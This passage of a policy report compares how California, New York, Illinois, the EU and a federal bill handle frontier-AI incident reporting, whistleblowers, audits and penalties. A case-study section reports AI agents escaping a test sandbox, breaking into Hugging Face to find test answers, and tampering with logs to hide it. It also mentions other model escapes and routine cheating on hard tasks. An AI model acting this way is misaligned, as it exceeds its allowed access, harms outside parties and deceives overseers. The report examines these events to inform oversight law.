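| Weights stolen or altered | Only if death or bodily injury results | Same | Yes | Yes under the Code, as a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Loss of control | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | Same | Yes | Depends on the harm |
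| Model deceives its developer | Only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Same | Same | Depends on the harm |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Act: without undue delay. Code: 2, 5, 10 or 15 days |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New York: office in the Department of Financial Services. Illinois: emergency management agency | Commerce official; state attorneys general who opt in | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
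| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records law | New York's office may share reports with other agencies | Only staff who need to know | The Act's confidentiality rules |

The Code gives signatories two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for the other kinds of harm. They must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

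The two states' deadlines also run from different starting points. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident. New York's 72 hours can begin once the developer reasonably believes that an incident has occurred, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Suppose an alarm goes off on Monday, and engineers confirm on Friday that a model has caused an injury. In California, the developer could argue that it discovered the incident on Friday. In New York, if Monday's evidence supported a reasonable belief, the report would be due on Thursday, before the engineers confirmed the injury.

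If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, California and New York require the developer to tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The FRONTIER Act has a similar rule. In New York, the developer must still file the ordinary report within 72 hours.

The state reports can be short. California requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use. New York requires the same, according to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk. Developers may amend a report when they learn more, but neither statute requires them to. New York's office can ask for more through its rule-making power, and it can approve federal rules as another way to meet the reporting duty, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

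Members of the public can report incidents too. In California, they use the same confidential portal as developers, which the state's emergency office runs (Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*). The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

### When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI internally tested the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. It switched off safety filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the agents to an environment without internet access. Some of the agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data sets. Nobody had told them to attack another company, and they were apparently looking for the answers to the test.

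Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, testified in the Senate that OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents and that roughly 700 took part in the attack (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and said so publicly the next day. OpenAI had noticed irregular activity as early as May, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

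The table applies each text to these facts, including texts that were not in force. It counts the deadlines from 20 July.

| Text | Did it apply in July 2026? | Was the incident reportable? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes | Officials said no; the deception category is arguable | 4 August |
| New York RAISE Act | No | Same question as in California | 23 July |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | Same question as in California | 23 July |
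| FRONTIER Act | No, a bill | Probably, as loss of control | 23 July |
| EU AI Act | Yes, for models on the EU market | Uncertain | No fixed date |
| EU Code | Yes, OpenAI had signed | Probably, if the Act covered the models | 25 July |

Under California law, only the deception category could make the attack reportable, because it caused no known injuries and limited financial damage. In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell from public information whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. There is now much better evidence that they did. Painter told senators in September that the agents had spent days trying to conceal their cheating, including by interfering with logs.

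It is less clear whether the exception for evaluations applied. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's narrower reading fits the statute better, because the exception covers only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking. In an earlier test, a researcher challenged Anthropic's Mythos model to break out of an isolated system and send a message, so Mythos was following instructions when it did, whereas nobody asked OpenAI's agents to fake their records or attack a real company.

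The hardest condition to meet is "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena think that an attack that did so little damage falls far short of a catastrophe as the law defines it. However, the test under SB 53 is what the behaviour demonstrates about future risk, not how much damage it did. Unsupervised cyberattacks and escape from a developer's control are both on the statute's list of ways a model could cause a catastrophe. A company could reasonably take either view, which is a serious weakness in a rule that relies on companies to report themselves.

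The state took the narrower view. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. Some of the best public evidence of deception came later that month, when METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published their detailed account of the agents' behaviour. New York and Illinois would face the same uncertainty with a shorter deadline.

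Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. His argument is reasonable, because the bill's definition included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, and it did not require an injury. But the behaviour still had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI could have disputed that under SB 1047 as well.

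The federal bill in the U.S. House of Representatives counts "loss of control" of a frontier model as an incident, with no further condition. Agents that leave a closed environment and attack a stranger seem to fit. But the bill does not define the phrase, and Arnold and Llerena warn that such terms are hard to define and arguably do not cover this case. A developer might argue that it never lost control because it could have shut the agents down at any time, but that argument would be weak here because OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until a week after it ended.

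The bill's 72 hours would start when the developer had enough facts to reasonably believe that a reportable incident had occurred. If the irregular activity in May already showed agents escaping their limits, the deadline would have passed weeks before the attack. The 72 hours would probably not have started in May if the activity showed only that the agents were cheating on a test.

The EU's AI Act covers models on the EU market, so it is doubtful that it applies to the unreleased model. If OpenAI already offered GPT-5.6 Sol in the EU, it had duties for that model, but it is not settled whether they extended to an internal test with the filters off. The break-in would also have to count as a serious incident, most plausibly on the ground of serious harm to property, but when KQED reported on the attack, it was still unclear whether the agents had taken customer or partner data. The Code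 is more specific, because its five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches expressly includes cyberattacks.

OpenAI went public on 21 July, before any deadline counted from 20 July would have expired. A spokesperson also told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. OpenAI's control over what outsiders could learn was a larger problem than the timing of its disclosure, unless it should have recognised the incident much earlier.

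Arnold and Llerena list details that a brief statutory report would not include, such as how hard the test environment was to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether earlier incidents should have warned it. OpenAI let METR and Redwood investigate, but limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had investigated and fixed the failure. By September a Senate subcommittee was examining the company's response, according to Reuters.

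Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53. Similar breakouts that Anthropic and Meta disclosed did not trigger the law either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

### Who can speak up from inside a company?

If a company does not report an incident, its employees may be the only people who can. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing "covered employees" for certain disclosures, or from using contracts and policies to prevent those disclosures. These are employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The definition covers an engineer on a safety team, but probably not a salesperson who sees the same evidence.

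To be protected from retaliation, a covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee can tell the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem, but the law does not list journalists. An employee who wins a retaliation case can recover legal fees.

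Large frontier developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for covered employees who believe in good faith that there is such a danger or violation. The company must give the person who raised the concern monthly updates. It must also share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any whom the employee has accused of wrongdoing.

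These rights cover more than the company has a duty to report. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that a developer does not have to tell the Office of Emergency Services about a specific and substantial danger of this kind. If a safety engineer had seen OpenAI's agents escaping in June and reasonably feared a catastrophic attack, the law could have protected the engineer for telling the attorney general, even if the company had no duty to tell the state anything.

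The same article identifies two gaps. Outside firms that evaluate models get no protection from retaliation, although they may be the first to find a problem. Protection also requires that the danger involve one of the law's listed catastrophic risks, so a warning about smaller hacks might not qualify. General employment law may help in some of those cases, because California protects employees who report suspected violations of other laws. A nonprofit has sued OpenAI under the state's computer-access law over the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit". An employee who reported the attack and reasonably believed it broke that law could be protected even if SB 53 didn't apply.

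Other places rely more on general law. The RAISE Act has no employee protections, but New York's labour law already protects workers, including former employees and independent contractors, who report violations or substantial dangers to public safety. Illinois's whistleblower rules start in 2027. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive applies to breaches of the AI Act. It covers employees, former staff, contractors and job applicants, and requires organisations with at least 50 workers to have an internal reporting channel.

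The FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower section. An employee, like any member of the public, could confidentially report a critical safety incident, but the Commerce official would not have to review the report, and nothing in the bill would stop the company from firing the employee. The bill gives no reporting route to an employee who knows that the company is ignoring its safety framework but has not seen an incident. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, slightly overstated the gap when it objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill as introduced gives whistleblowers no avenue to report violations.

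### Should developers have to report near misses?

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. The day before it disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI revealed that a different unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted on GitHub, a code-sharing site. KQED mentions no victim in its account, but the event was an early sign of a problem that had already become much worse elsewhere in the company.

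The case for reporting such events is that governments need the information before a disaster. They will hear about an attack that kills 50 people even if the developer doesn't report it. Arnold and Llerena also argue that current definitions often require a developer to determine what happened before it reports. Establishing whether a model deceived anyone or became more dangerous may take an investigation, and an early report is supposed to help officials decide whether to investigate.

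Another drawback of voluntary disclosure is that companies that are open about their failures attract more criticism than those that keep quiet. By late July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that models had escaped their limits. KQED noted that this did not mean other developers had nothing to disclose. Meta later announced an incident of its own, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to an undisclosed hijacking of a German website in May. A common reporting duty would make it easier to compare companies and harder for one to benefit from silence.

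A very broad reporting duty could overwhelm regulators. METR found in its tests that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on the hardest tasks. If a developer runs 10,000 agents and 1% of them try to deceive it, a rule that covered every attempt would produce 100 reports from one test, and a small state office could miss the important one. California's emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. The risk of overload is a good reason to set some threshold, but not to require death or injury before an incident must be reported.

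Companies might also search less thoroughly for problems if each one they found led to paperwork and unwelcome attention. Arnold and Llerena suggest minimum requirements for risk assessments, so that a company cannot avoid reporting by not testing. They would also let companies combine and anonymise some reports.

A detailed report could also expose a security flaw that the developer has not fixed, perhaps in software that thousands of other organisations use. If the report leaked, it would help attackers. But those organisations cannot protect themselves from a flaw they do not know about. The developer could send a short notice first and the technical details after the repair, which would reduce the risk of a leak. The agency could then warn affected companies without publishing the full report. Arnold and Llerena add that the AI Act allows the EU to share confidential information with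 other countries under suitable agreements, so American officials might learn about some incidents from Europe.

The Code of Practice requires signatories who report a serious incident to include related patterns from their monitoring, which can include data on near misses. They do not have to report a near miss on its own. The November outline of a revised FRONTIER Act would add near misses to the federal bill.

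A sensible rule would treat an agent that cheats inside a test differently from one that escapes it. Companies could summarise cheating every few months, as they already do with assessments of internal use. They should promptly report an escape, a theft of model weights or an attack on an outsider, even if nobody is hurt, because these events are serious and should be rare enough for an agency to examine individually. This would add little work for developers, because state reports don't have to contain much.

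Too little reporting is the more immediate problem in California. By 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature its first annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Under the office's reading of SB 53, it need not mention the Hugging Face attack in that report.

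## Who checks what developers say?

No American law now in force requires an outsider to check a frontier developer's safety claims. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, but the auditors will check whether a company obeyed the law, not whether its safety framework is good enough. The FRONTIER Act would have licensed assessors judge the framework itself, but only for the largest developers. In the EU, signatories to the Code of Practice must normally let outside experts test their most capable models, and the Commission can also test models itself. Under the American laws and bills, the developer chooses and pays the people who check it.

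### Three different checks

Suppose a company's framework forbids releasing a model that succeeds in more than 50% of its attempts to break into a simulated bank network. The company's testers measure 40%, and it releases the model. An auditor can confirm from the records that the company followed its framework. A security specialist might still object that the 50% limit is far too lenient. Another team, with better tools and more time, might get the same model to succeed in 70% of attempts.

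This release would pass a compliance audit, but it might fail an assessment of the framework's adequacy or an independent evaluation of the model. The laws differ in which of these checks they require.

| | Did the company follow its framework? | Is the framework adequate? | Is the model dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (in force) and New York (from 1 January 2027) | No outside audit | No outside assessment | The company decides how to use outside evaluators, and describes it |
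| Illinois (audits from 1 January 2028) | Yearly outside audit | No outside assessment | Same as California |
| FRONTIER Act (bill, July text) | Yearly outside audit of large developers | Licensed assessor, for very large developers | The licensed assessor weighs the model's risks and benefits |
| EU AI Act and Code (in force; in use) | The company's own review; the AI Office can investigate | The AI Office can judge | Outside evaluators, with exceptions; the Commission can test |

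### Yearly audits in Illinois

A large frontier developer in Illinois must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) suggests that developers use the delay to work out how the audit fits with their compliance programmes for California and New York.

Under the text that the Illinois Senate passed, the auditor checks compliance with only one section of the act, which covers the developer's framework, transparency reports, summaries of risks from internal use, and misleading statements. A different section requires developers to report critical safety incidents. A developer that failed to report an incident could therefore still get a clean audit, unless it had also violated its own framework.

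The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience working with specialists in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The state does not license auditors.

The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The text gives the auditor no express right to interview staff or run tests on a model.

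The auditor's report must state whether the developer "substantially complied", explain any material departures and assess the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials also get the redacted copy, and the developer may keep the redactions even when officials ask for the report. Officials will therefore find it hard to judge whether the developer removed too much.

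### California's laws on auditors

Two California laws of 9 September 2026 regulate auditors without requiring any developer to hire one.

SB 813 lets the state designate qualified auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs). Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to set the application requirements, the criteria for designation and the procedures for ending a designation. Applicants must show their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. An IVO may charge the companies it assesses reasonable market rates, but it must not depend on them for its management or operations.

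The office of Sen. McNerney, the Democrat who wrote SB 813, describes the bill as a voluntary framework. Each IVO will report yearly to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any changes in its funding or governance, but it will not have to report what it found at any company.

An early version of the bill gave developers a stronger reason to take part. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise, according to the legislative digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Under the final law, an audit is relevant but not conclusive evidence in such a case. Without the presumption, demand for IVOs may depend on whether customers, insurers or other states ask for their assessments. Legislators also dropped a proposed state commission that would have written minimum standards for legal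 compliance and a more demanding set reflecting emerging best practice, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

From 1 January 2029, the second law, AB 1405, will bar unregistered auditors from selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" in California, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The term means an audit of the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. A review of a developer's compliance with SB 53 should therefore count, but a laboratory that only measures what a model knows about biology probably does not need to register.

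An auditor registers by supplying its business details, any certifications and a description of its procedures. The act requires no entry examination, and the state must publish a statement that registration is not an endorsement. The rules on conduct are stricter. An auditor may not review its own work, or assign someone who was materially involved in the same subject at the company during the previous 12 months. It must list any gaps in the evidence or access it received. Accountants can follow their profession's standards instead of the act's rules on independence and reports.

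Legislators weakened one protection before passing the act. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final act bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit.

### Who tests the models themselves?

The EU Code has the most specific rules on outside testing. In the safety chapter by Samwald and colleagues, signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, as well as running their own tests. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through this process. They can also skip it if they searched early for a suitable evaluator, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint one. They must then treat the missing evaluation as a source of extra uncertainty when they decide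 whether the risk is acceptable.

The second exception is realistic because few organisations can do this work. It also relaxes the duty when evaluators are scarce, although the company must still justify its decision in the model report it sends to the AI Office.

The Commission can also test models without relying on evaluators the company selected. Under the AI Act, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model if the documents it has requested are not enough to determine whether the company complies, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and require access to the model, including its source code. But the Office does not have to use these powers, so a developer can put a model on the market that no government has tested.

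The nearest American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that replaced the US AI Safety Institute in 2025. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements and cannot compel a developer to take part. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent product. By combining them with another technique, CAISI's testers could take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

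That example concerned an ordinary security defect, which a company has every reason to fix. A finding that a profitable model was too dangerous to release would be a harder test of a voluntary arrangement. The confidential federal review scheme may produce such findings, but outsiders might never learn of them.

### What would an auditor measure against?

Illinois tells auditors to follow generally accepted standards, but standards for financial accounts do not cover how to judge a dangerous model. AB 1405 allows for this problem by requiring auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

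The available standards mostly concern management. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets out how an organisation should govern its use of AI. An auditor can use it to check that a company has assigned responsibilities and keeps records, but it sets no limit on how much help a model may give someone who wants to make a virus. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which includes CAISI, publishes voluntary guidance, and frontier developers can cite that guidance in their frameworks without adopting a fixed limit.

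European standards have more legal force. The main bodies working on AI standards are CEN and CENELEC, whose members are national standards organisations. Once the Commission accepts one of their standards and publishes a reference to it in the EU's official journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the duties it covers. The AI Act extends this arrangement to general-purpose models and lets developers rely on the Code until such a standard exists. But the Commission's original 2023 request to the two bodies concerned high-risk systems such as recruitment software, and they missed the first deadline in 2025.

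Standards take years partly because many parties have to agree on them. They also depend on knowledge that developers have. California's working groups on IVO standards must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. Competitors may expose each other's weak arguments, but they share an interest in standards that all of them can easily meet.

### From an IVO's licence to a 72-hour referral

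The U.S. House bill would separate the compliance audit from the assessment of adequacy. Every large developer would hire an auditor each year to check whether it had followed its framework. Much of the wording matches the Illinois text, though the federal auditor would also have timely access to staff and systems. But the federal audit would not cover transparency reports or filings on internal use.

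Very large developers would also need a licensed IVO. To get a licence, a firm would submit a plan to the Commerce official in charge of AI security. The plan would cover its tests, its staff, its procedure for prescribing corrections, and how it would keep its methods up to date. The official would have to find that the firm was independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan was adequate "to ensure" acceptable risk mitigation in the models the firm assessed. No plan could meet this condition if it is read literally, because the developer controls the safeguards and might ignore the IVO's advice.

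A very large developer would have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO) within a year of the first licence being granted to an IVO with the capacity to do the work. If no suitable organisation applied for a licence, the duty would never begin.

The IVO would then monitor the developer continuously, including its internal use of models, and report to the developer and the Commerce official simultaneously at least every six months. For example, an IVO might deliver a favourable report with recommended corrections on 1 June, then conclude on 1 September that the model's new hacking abilities have invalidated that report and created an imminent catastrophic risk.

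| Latest date | Step |
|---|---|
| 15 June | The developer tells the IVO which corrections it has made or will make |
| 22 June | The IVO gives its opinion on whether those corrections are enough |
| 1 July | The developer files its response with the official, and publishes a summary and a redacted report |
| 4 September | The IVO refers the imminent risk to the Secretary of Commerce |
| 8 September | The IVO sends a supplemental report to the developer and the official |
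| 29 September | The developer files its response to the supplemental report, with the IVO's opinion |

After the referral, the Secretary would consider an emergency order to restrict the model. The 72 hours start only when the IVO reaches its conclusion, so an IVO that wanted more evidence could investigate for weeks after the first warning sign.

The bill also defines an "imminent" catastrophic risk loosely, as one that is "present or impending". One IVO might treat any catastrophic risk in a model already on sale as present and refer it at once, while another might wait for signs that an attack was close. The rules the Commerce official would write could narrow this difference.

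An IVO could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out not to meet the standard, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction, and the model failed because the developer didn't make it. This gives IVOs a reason to record the problems they find. But the bill would protect them from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except where wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. Without some protection, firms might refuse to assess models whose failure could bankrupt them, but under this bill a merely careless IVO would risk its licence without having to compensate victims.

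### Could anyone apply the test of adequacy?

The standard for an IVO's assessment is whether a developer's safeguards are adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The assessor must consider the probability and size of both. In simplified form, with a single possible catastrophe, a model passes if:

B > p × L

Suppose a model's expected benefit, B, is $20 billion a year, and the loss from a catastrophe, L, would be $1 trillion. If the yearly probability of the catastrophe, p, is 1%, the expected loss is $10 billion, which is less than the benefit, so the model passes. If p is 3%, the expected loss is $30 billion and the model fails. The decision depends on whether p is above or below 2%, and an assessor has no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate it.

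The benefits are uncertain too. The developer would supply many of the forecasts and would gain from optimistic ones. The bill does not specify whether these benefits include the developer's profits, or benefits that users could get from a rival's model anyway.

Even with perfect numbers, the test would give some strange results. A model worth $100 billion a year would pass even if it had a 9% chance each year of causing a trillion-dollar disaster, because the test allows more risk from more valuable models. It also doesn't account for the fact that the victims may not be the people who benefit.

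The test also depends on the total balance, not on whether the developer could take another precaution. Suppose a $5 million filter would reduce the first model's yearly risk from 1% to 0.1%. The filter would cut the expected loss by $9 billion, but the model already passes without it. A court applying ordinary negligence law could ask why the developer had not installed such a cheap filter.

The US Food and Drug Administration weighs benefits against risks for every new medicine, but it has clinical trial results and makes the decision itself. Under the FRONTIER Act, a firm chosen by the developer would make the first judgement, with much weaker evidence.

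An assessor could still apply the test in extreme cases, such as a model with modest uses that reliably helps novices make a dangerous pathogen. For other cases, the Commerce official could turn the general test into specific ones. The bill already calls for minimum requirements for assessments, and these could list which abilities require particular safeguards and what evidence would show that the safeguards work. Without such rules, two competent IVOs could reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and a developer could hire the more lenient one.

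### Can an auditor be independent of the company that pays it?

Illinois, SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act's section on compliance audits forbid fees that depend on the result. AB 1405 has no express ban, and the federal bill leaves the conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs to the Commerce official. Even with a ban, an auditor who writes a harsh report may lose next year's contract, because no bill or law in California, Illinois or Congress stops developers from choosing their own auditors.

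An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much an auditor's independence can matter. Industrial plants there chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and the plants reduced their pollution.

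The researchers changed several things together, so the result does not show how much the payment method alone mattered. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than the risk of a catastrophe. Still, the same remedies could work for compliance audits, where a second auditor can look at the same records. The FRONTIER Act includes a version of the rechecks, in which the Commerce official could order another assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings. It does not provide for random assignment or central payment.

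Auditors also face a conflict of interest when they do other work for the companies they audit. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned slightly more from consulting for Enron than from auditing it, and it approved accounts that concealed Enron's true financial position. Congress responded in 2002 by barring auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit and creating a public board to inspect audit firms. AB 1405 stops auditors from reviewing systems they designed, but Illinois does not expressly ban them from selling other services to the developer. Such a contract might count as a financial interest, but the text is unclear.

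AI evaluation has had its own problems with disclosure. The research organisation Epoch AI did not reveal until December 2024 that OpenAI had funded its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, and had access to most of the problems. Outsiders needed to know this to judge OpenAI's scores, although it does not prove that OpenAI misused the problems. The FRONTIER Act would require IVOs to report their funding sources, and Congress's audit office would examine the market's independence every year.

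### Access and expertise

An independent auditor can miss a serious problem if the company decides what it can examine. OpenAI, for example, limited what METR and Redwood Research could examine after the attack on Hugging Face. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would have a legal right of access to staff, systems and unredacted records. Its report would have to describe any material limits on access, so that readers would at least know what it could not check.

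People qualified to audit AI developers are scarce. MultiState notes in *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* that Illinois has left roughly a year and a half to build the expertise its audits need. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee reports that when California considered an earlier version of AB 1405 in 2025, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, warned that AI auditing was still developing and audits were costly.

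Strict independence rules could make the shortage worse. Many people who know how to test frontier models learned to do so at the companies that build them. The test in SB 813 is whether an IVO is independent of the company it assesses, which leaves room for former employees of other developers. The federal bill would require independence from the AI industry as a whole. It would let IVOs subcontract specialised work, but subcontractors would have to follow the same conflict-of-interest rules. It would be better to accept industry experience but restrict current financial ties and recent work for the developer under review.

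An audit requirement can also fail because companies decide for themselves that it does not apply to them. New York City has required yearly bias audits of certain automated hiring tools since 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) examined 391 employers and found that only 18 had published an audit. Employers have wide discretion over whether their tools are covered, so the researchers could not tell how many had broken the law. Frontier AI laws give companies less room to exempt themselves, since few pass the compute threshold and New York State will keep a register of large developers.

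Some developers have offered closer access than any of these laws requires. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded third-party evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it. Evaluators who work inside a company could notice a problem during training or internal use, months before a yearly audit, but they might also grow close to the staff they are supposed to check. Government examiners work similarly inside the largest American banks, but their regulator can demand records and order changes, while embedded evaluators at an AI company will have only the authority the company has agreed to give them.

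## When can a government penalise a developer or stop a model?

California can fine a large frontier developer up to $1 million for a violation, and from 2027 New York and Illinois will be able to seek up to $3 million. None of these states' frontier AI laws lets an official halt a model. The European Commission can impose far larger fines and can tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Members of Congress have proposed stronger measures, from emergency suspensions to a ban on superintelligent AI, but none of their proposals is law.

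### What the fines would cost

In the three states, the attorney general has to sue, and a court sets the penalty. In the EU, the Commission imposes the fine itself if it finds that a developer broke the rules intentionally or through negligence. The table shows each maximum penalty for a company with $20 billion in annual turnover.

| | Maximum penalty | Who acts | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
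| California (in force) | $1 million per violation | State attorney general, in court | $1 million (0.005% of turnover) |
| New York (from 1 January 2027) | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | State attorney general, in court | $1 million or $3 million |
| Illinois (from 1 January 2027) | $3 million per violation | State attorney general, in court | $3 million (0.015%) |
| EU AI Act (in force) | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | $600 million (3%) |
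| FRONTIER Act (bill), ordinary violation | $1 million per violation per day | US attorney general or a participating state's, in court | $90 million after 90 days (0.45%) |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), breach of an emergency order | $10 million per violation per day | US attorney general, in court | $900 million after 90 days (4.5%) |

This company takes in about $55 million a day, so it earns enough to cover a $1 million penalty for one violation in 26 minutes. A $1 million daily penalty over 90 days comes to less than two days' turnover. The EU maximum is about 11 days' turnover. At the ordinary rate, a single violation of the FRONTIER Act would have to last 600 days to cost as much.

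Suppose the company would have to delay its next release by a month to follow its own safety framework, and the delay would cost it $50 million in profit. A single $1 million fine would not make the delay worthwhile, even if the company was certain to be caught. A 10% chance of the EU maximum of $600 million would, because the expected fine is $60 million. The company might also comply to protect its reputation. A state could raise the total fine by finding several violations in one episode, but California's law does not count each day as a separate violation.

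For smaller companies, the federal bill could be harsher than the EU rules. A start-up with $300 million in annual revenue that failed to publish a transparency report for 90 days could owe $90 million under the bill, or 30% of that revenue. The EU maximum would be €15 million. The start-up would face no penalty under California's SB 53, because the law's fines apply only to large frontier developers.

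Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, state attorneys general who opt in to receive federal reports could also sue and ask a court to order compliance. But if the U.S. attorney general then sued over the same violation, the state's case would pause until the federal one ended. The federal government could therefore take over the case if it wanted to treat the developer leniently.

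The bill also has a gap in its treatment of the largest developers. They could be fined for failing to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), denying it access or misleading the government about their response to its report, but not for ignoring its advice. Commerce's rules could specify when corrections are mandatory, but under the bill as written, a developer might avoid a fine by truthfully replying that it will make no changes. The government's main remedy would then be an emergency order, which requires a much more serious danger.

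### Who could stop a model, and on what evidence?

| Measure and legal status | What triggers it | Who decides | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: in force | A breach of the rules or a systemic risk | European Commission | No fixed deadline |
| FRONTIER Act: introduced bill | Imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | Immediately, if the danger leaves no time for notice |
| Anthropic's draft bill: private draft | A near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, from three causes | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | As fast as the court acts |
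| AI Kill Switch Act: proposed, not enacted | Certain catastrophic incidents | Secretary of Homeland Security | After the incident |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: introduced bill | A model meets the definition of superintelligence; a pause covers other advanced development | Congress, in advance | No case-by-case decision |
| National AI Charter Act: framework without bill text | The developer has not shown that a high-risk system is safe | A federal authority; Congress for large companies' charters | Before release |
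| Amodei's outline: principles without bill text | Unacceptable risk; for the waiting period, any new frontier model | A regulator; the waiting period is automatic | Before training, internal use or release |
| Hawley–Murphy and Trahan liability bills: proposed, not enacted | A hacking incident | A court | After the harm |

### The Commission's power over models on the market

After the Commission's AI Office has reviewed the developer's documents or tested the model, the Commission may open a structured dialogue with the developer before demanding any changes. If the developer offers adequate safeguards, the Commission can make that offer legally binding and close the matter.

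Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can request that a developer reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The Act sets no such test for a recall, even though a recall is more drastic. A recall request, like the others, need only be "necessary and appropriate".

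If the AI Office found that a chatbot gave novices reliable help with a dangerous virus, the Commission could ask the developer to block those answers, limit access to vetted laboratories or take the model off the European market. The developer would normally have at least ten working days to respond first, but the Commission could act sooner in an urgent case. If the developer refused, the Commission could fine it up to 3% of turnover.

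A developer can challenge a Commission measure in the EU's courts, but the measure stays in force during the case unless a judge suspends it. If the Commission wrongly leaves a dangerous model on sale, the Act sets no deadline for it to reconsider. These powers also concern the market, so they are poorly suited to a model that a company uses only internally. A recall also cannot retrieve model weights that people have already downloaded.

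### How a federal emergency order would work

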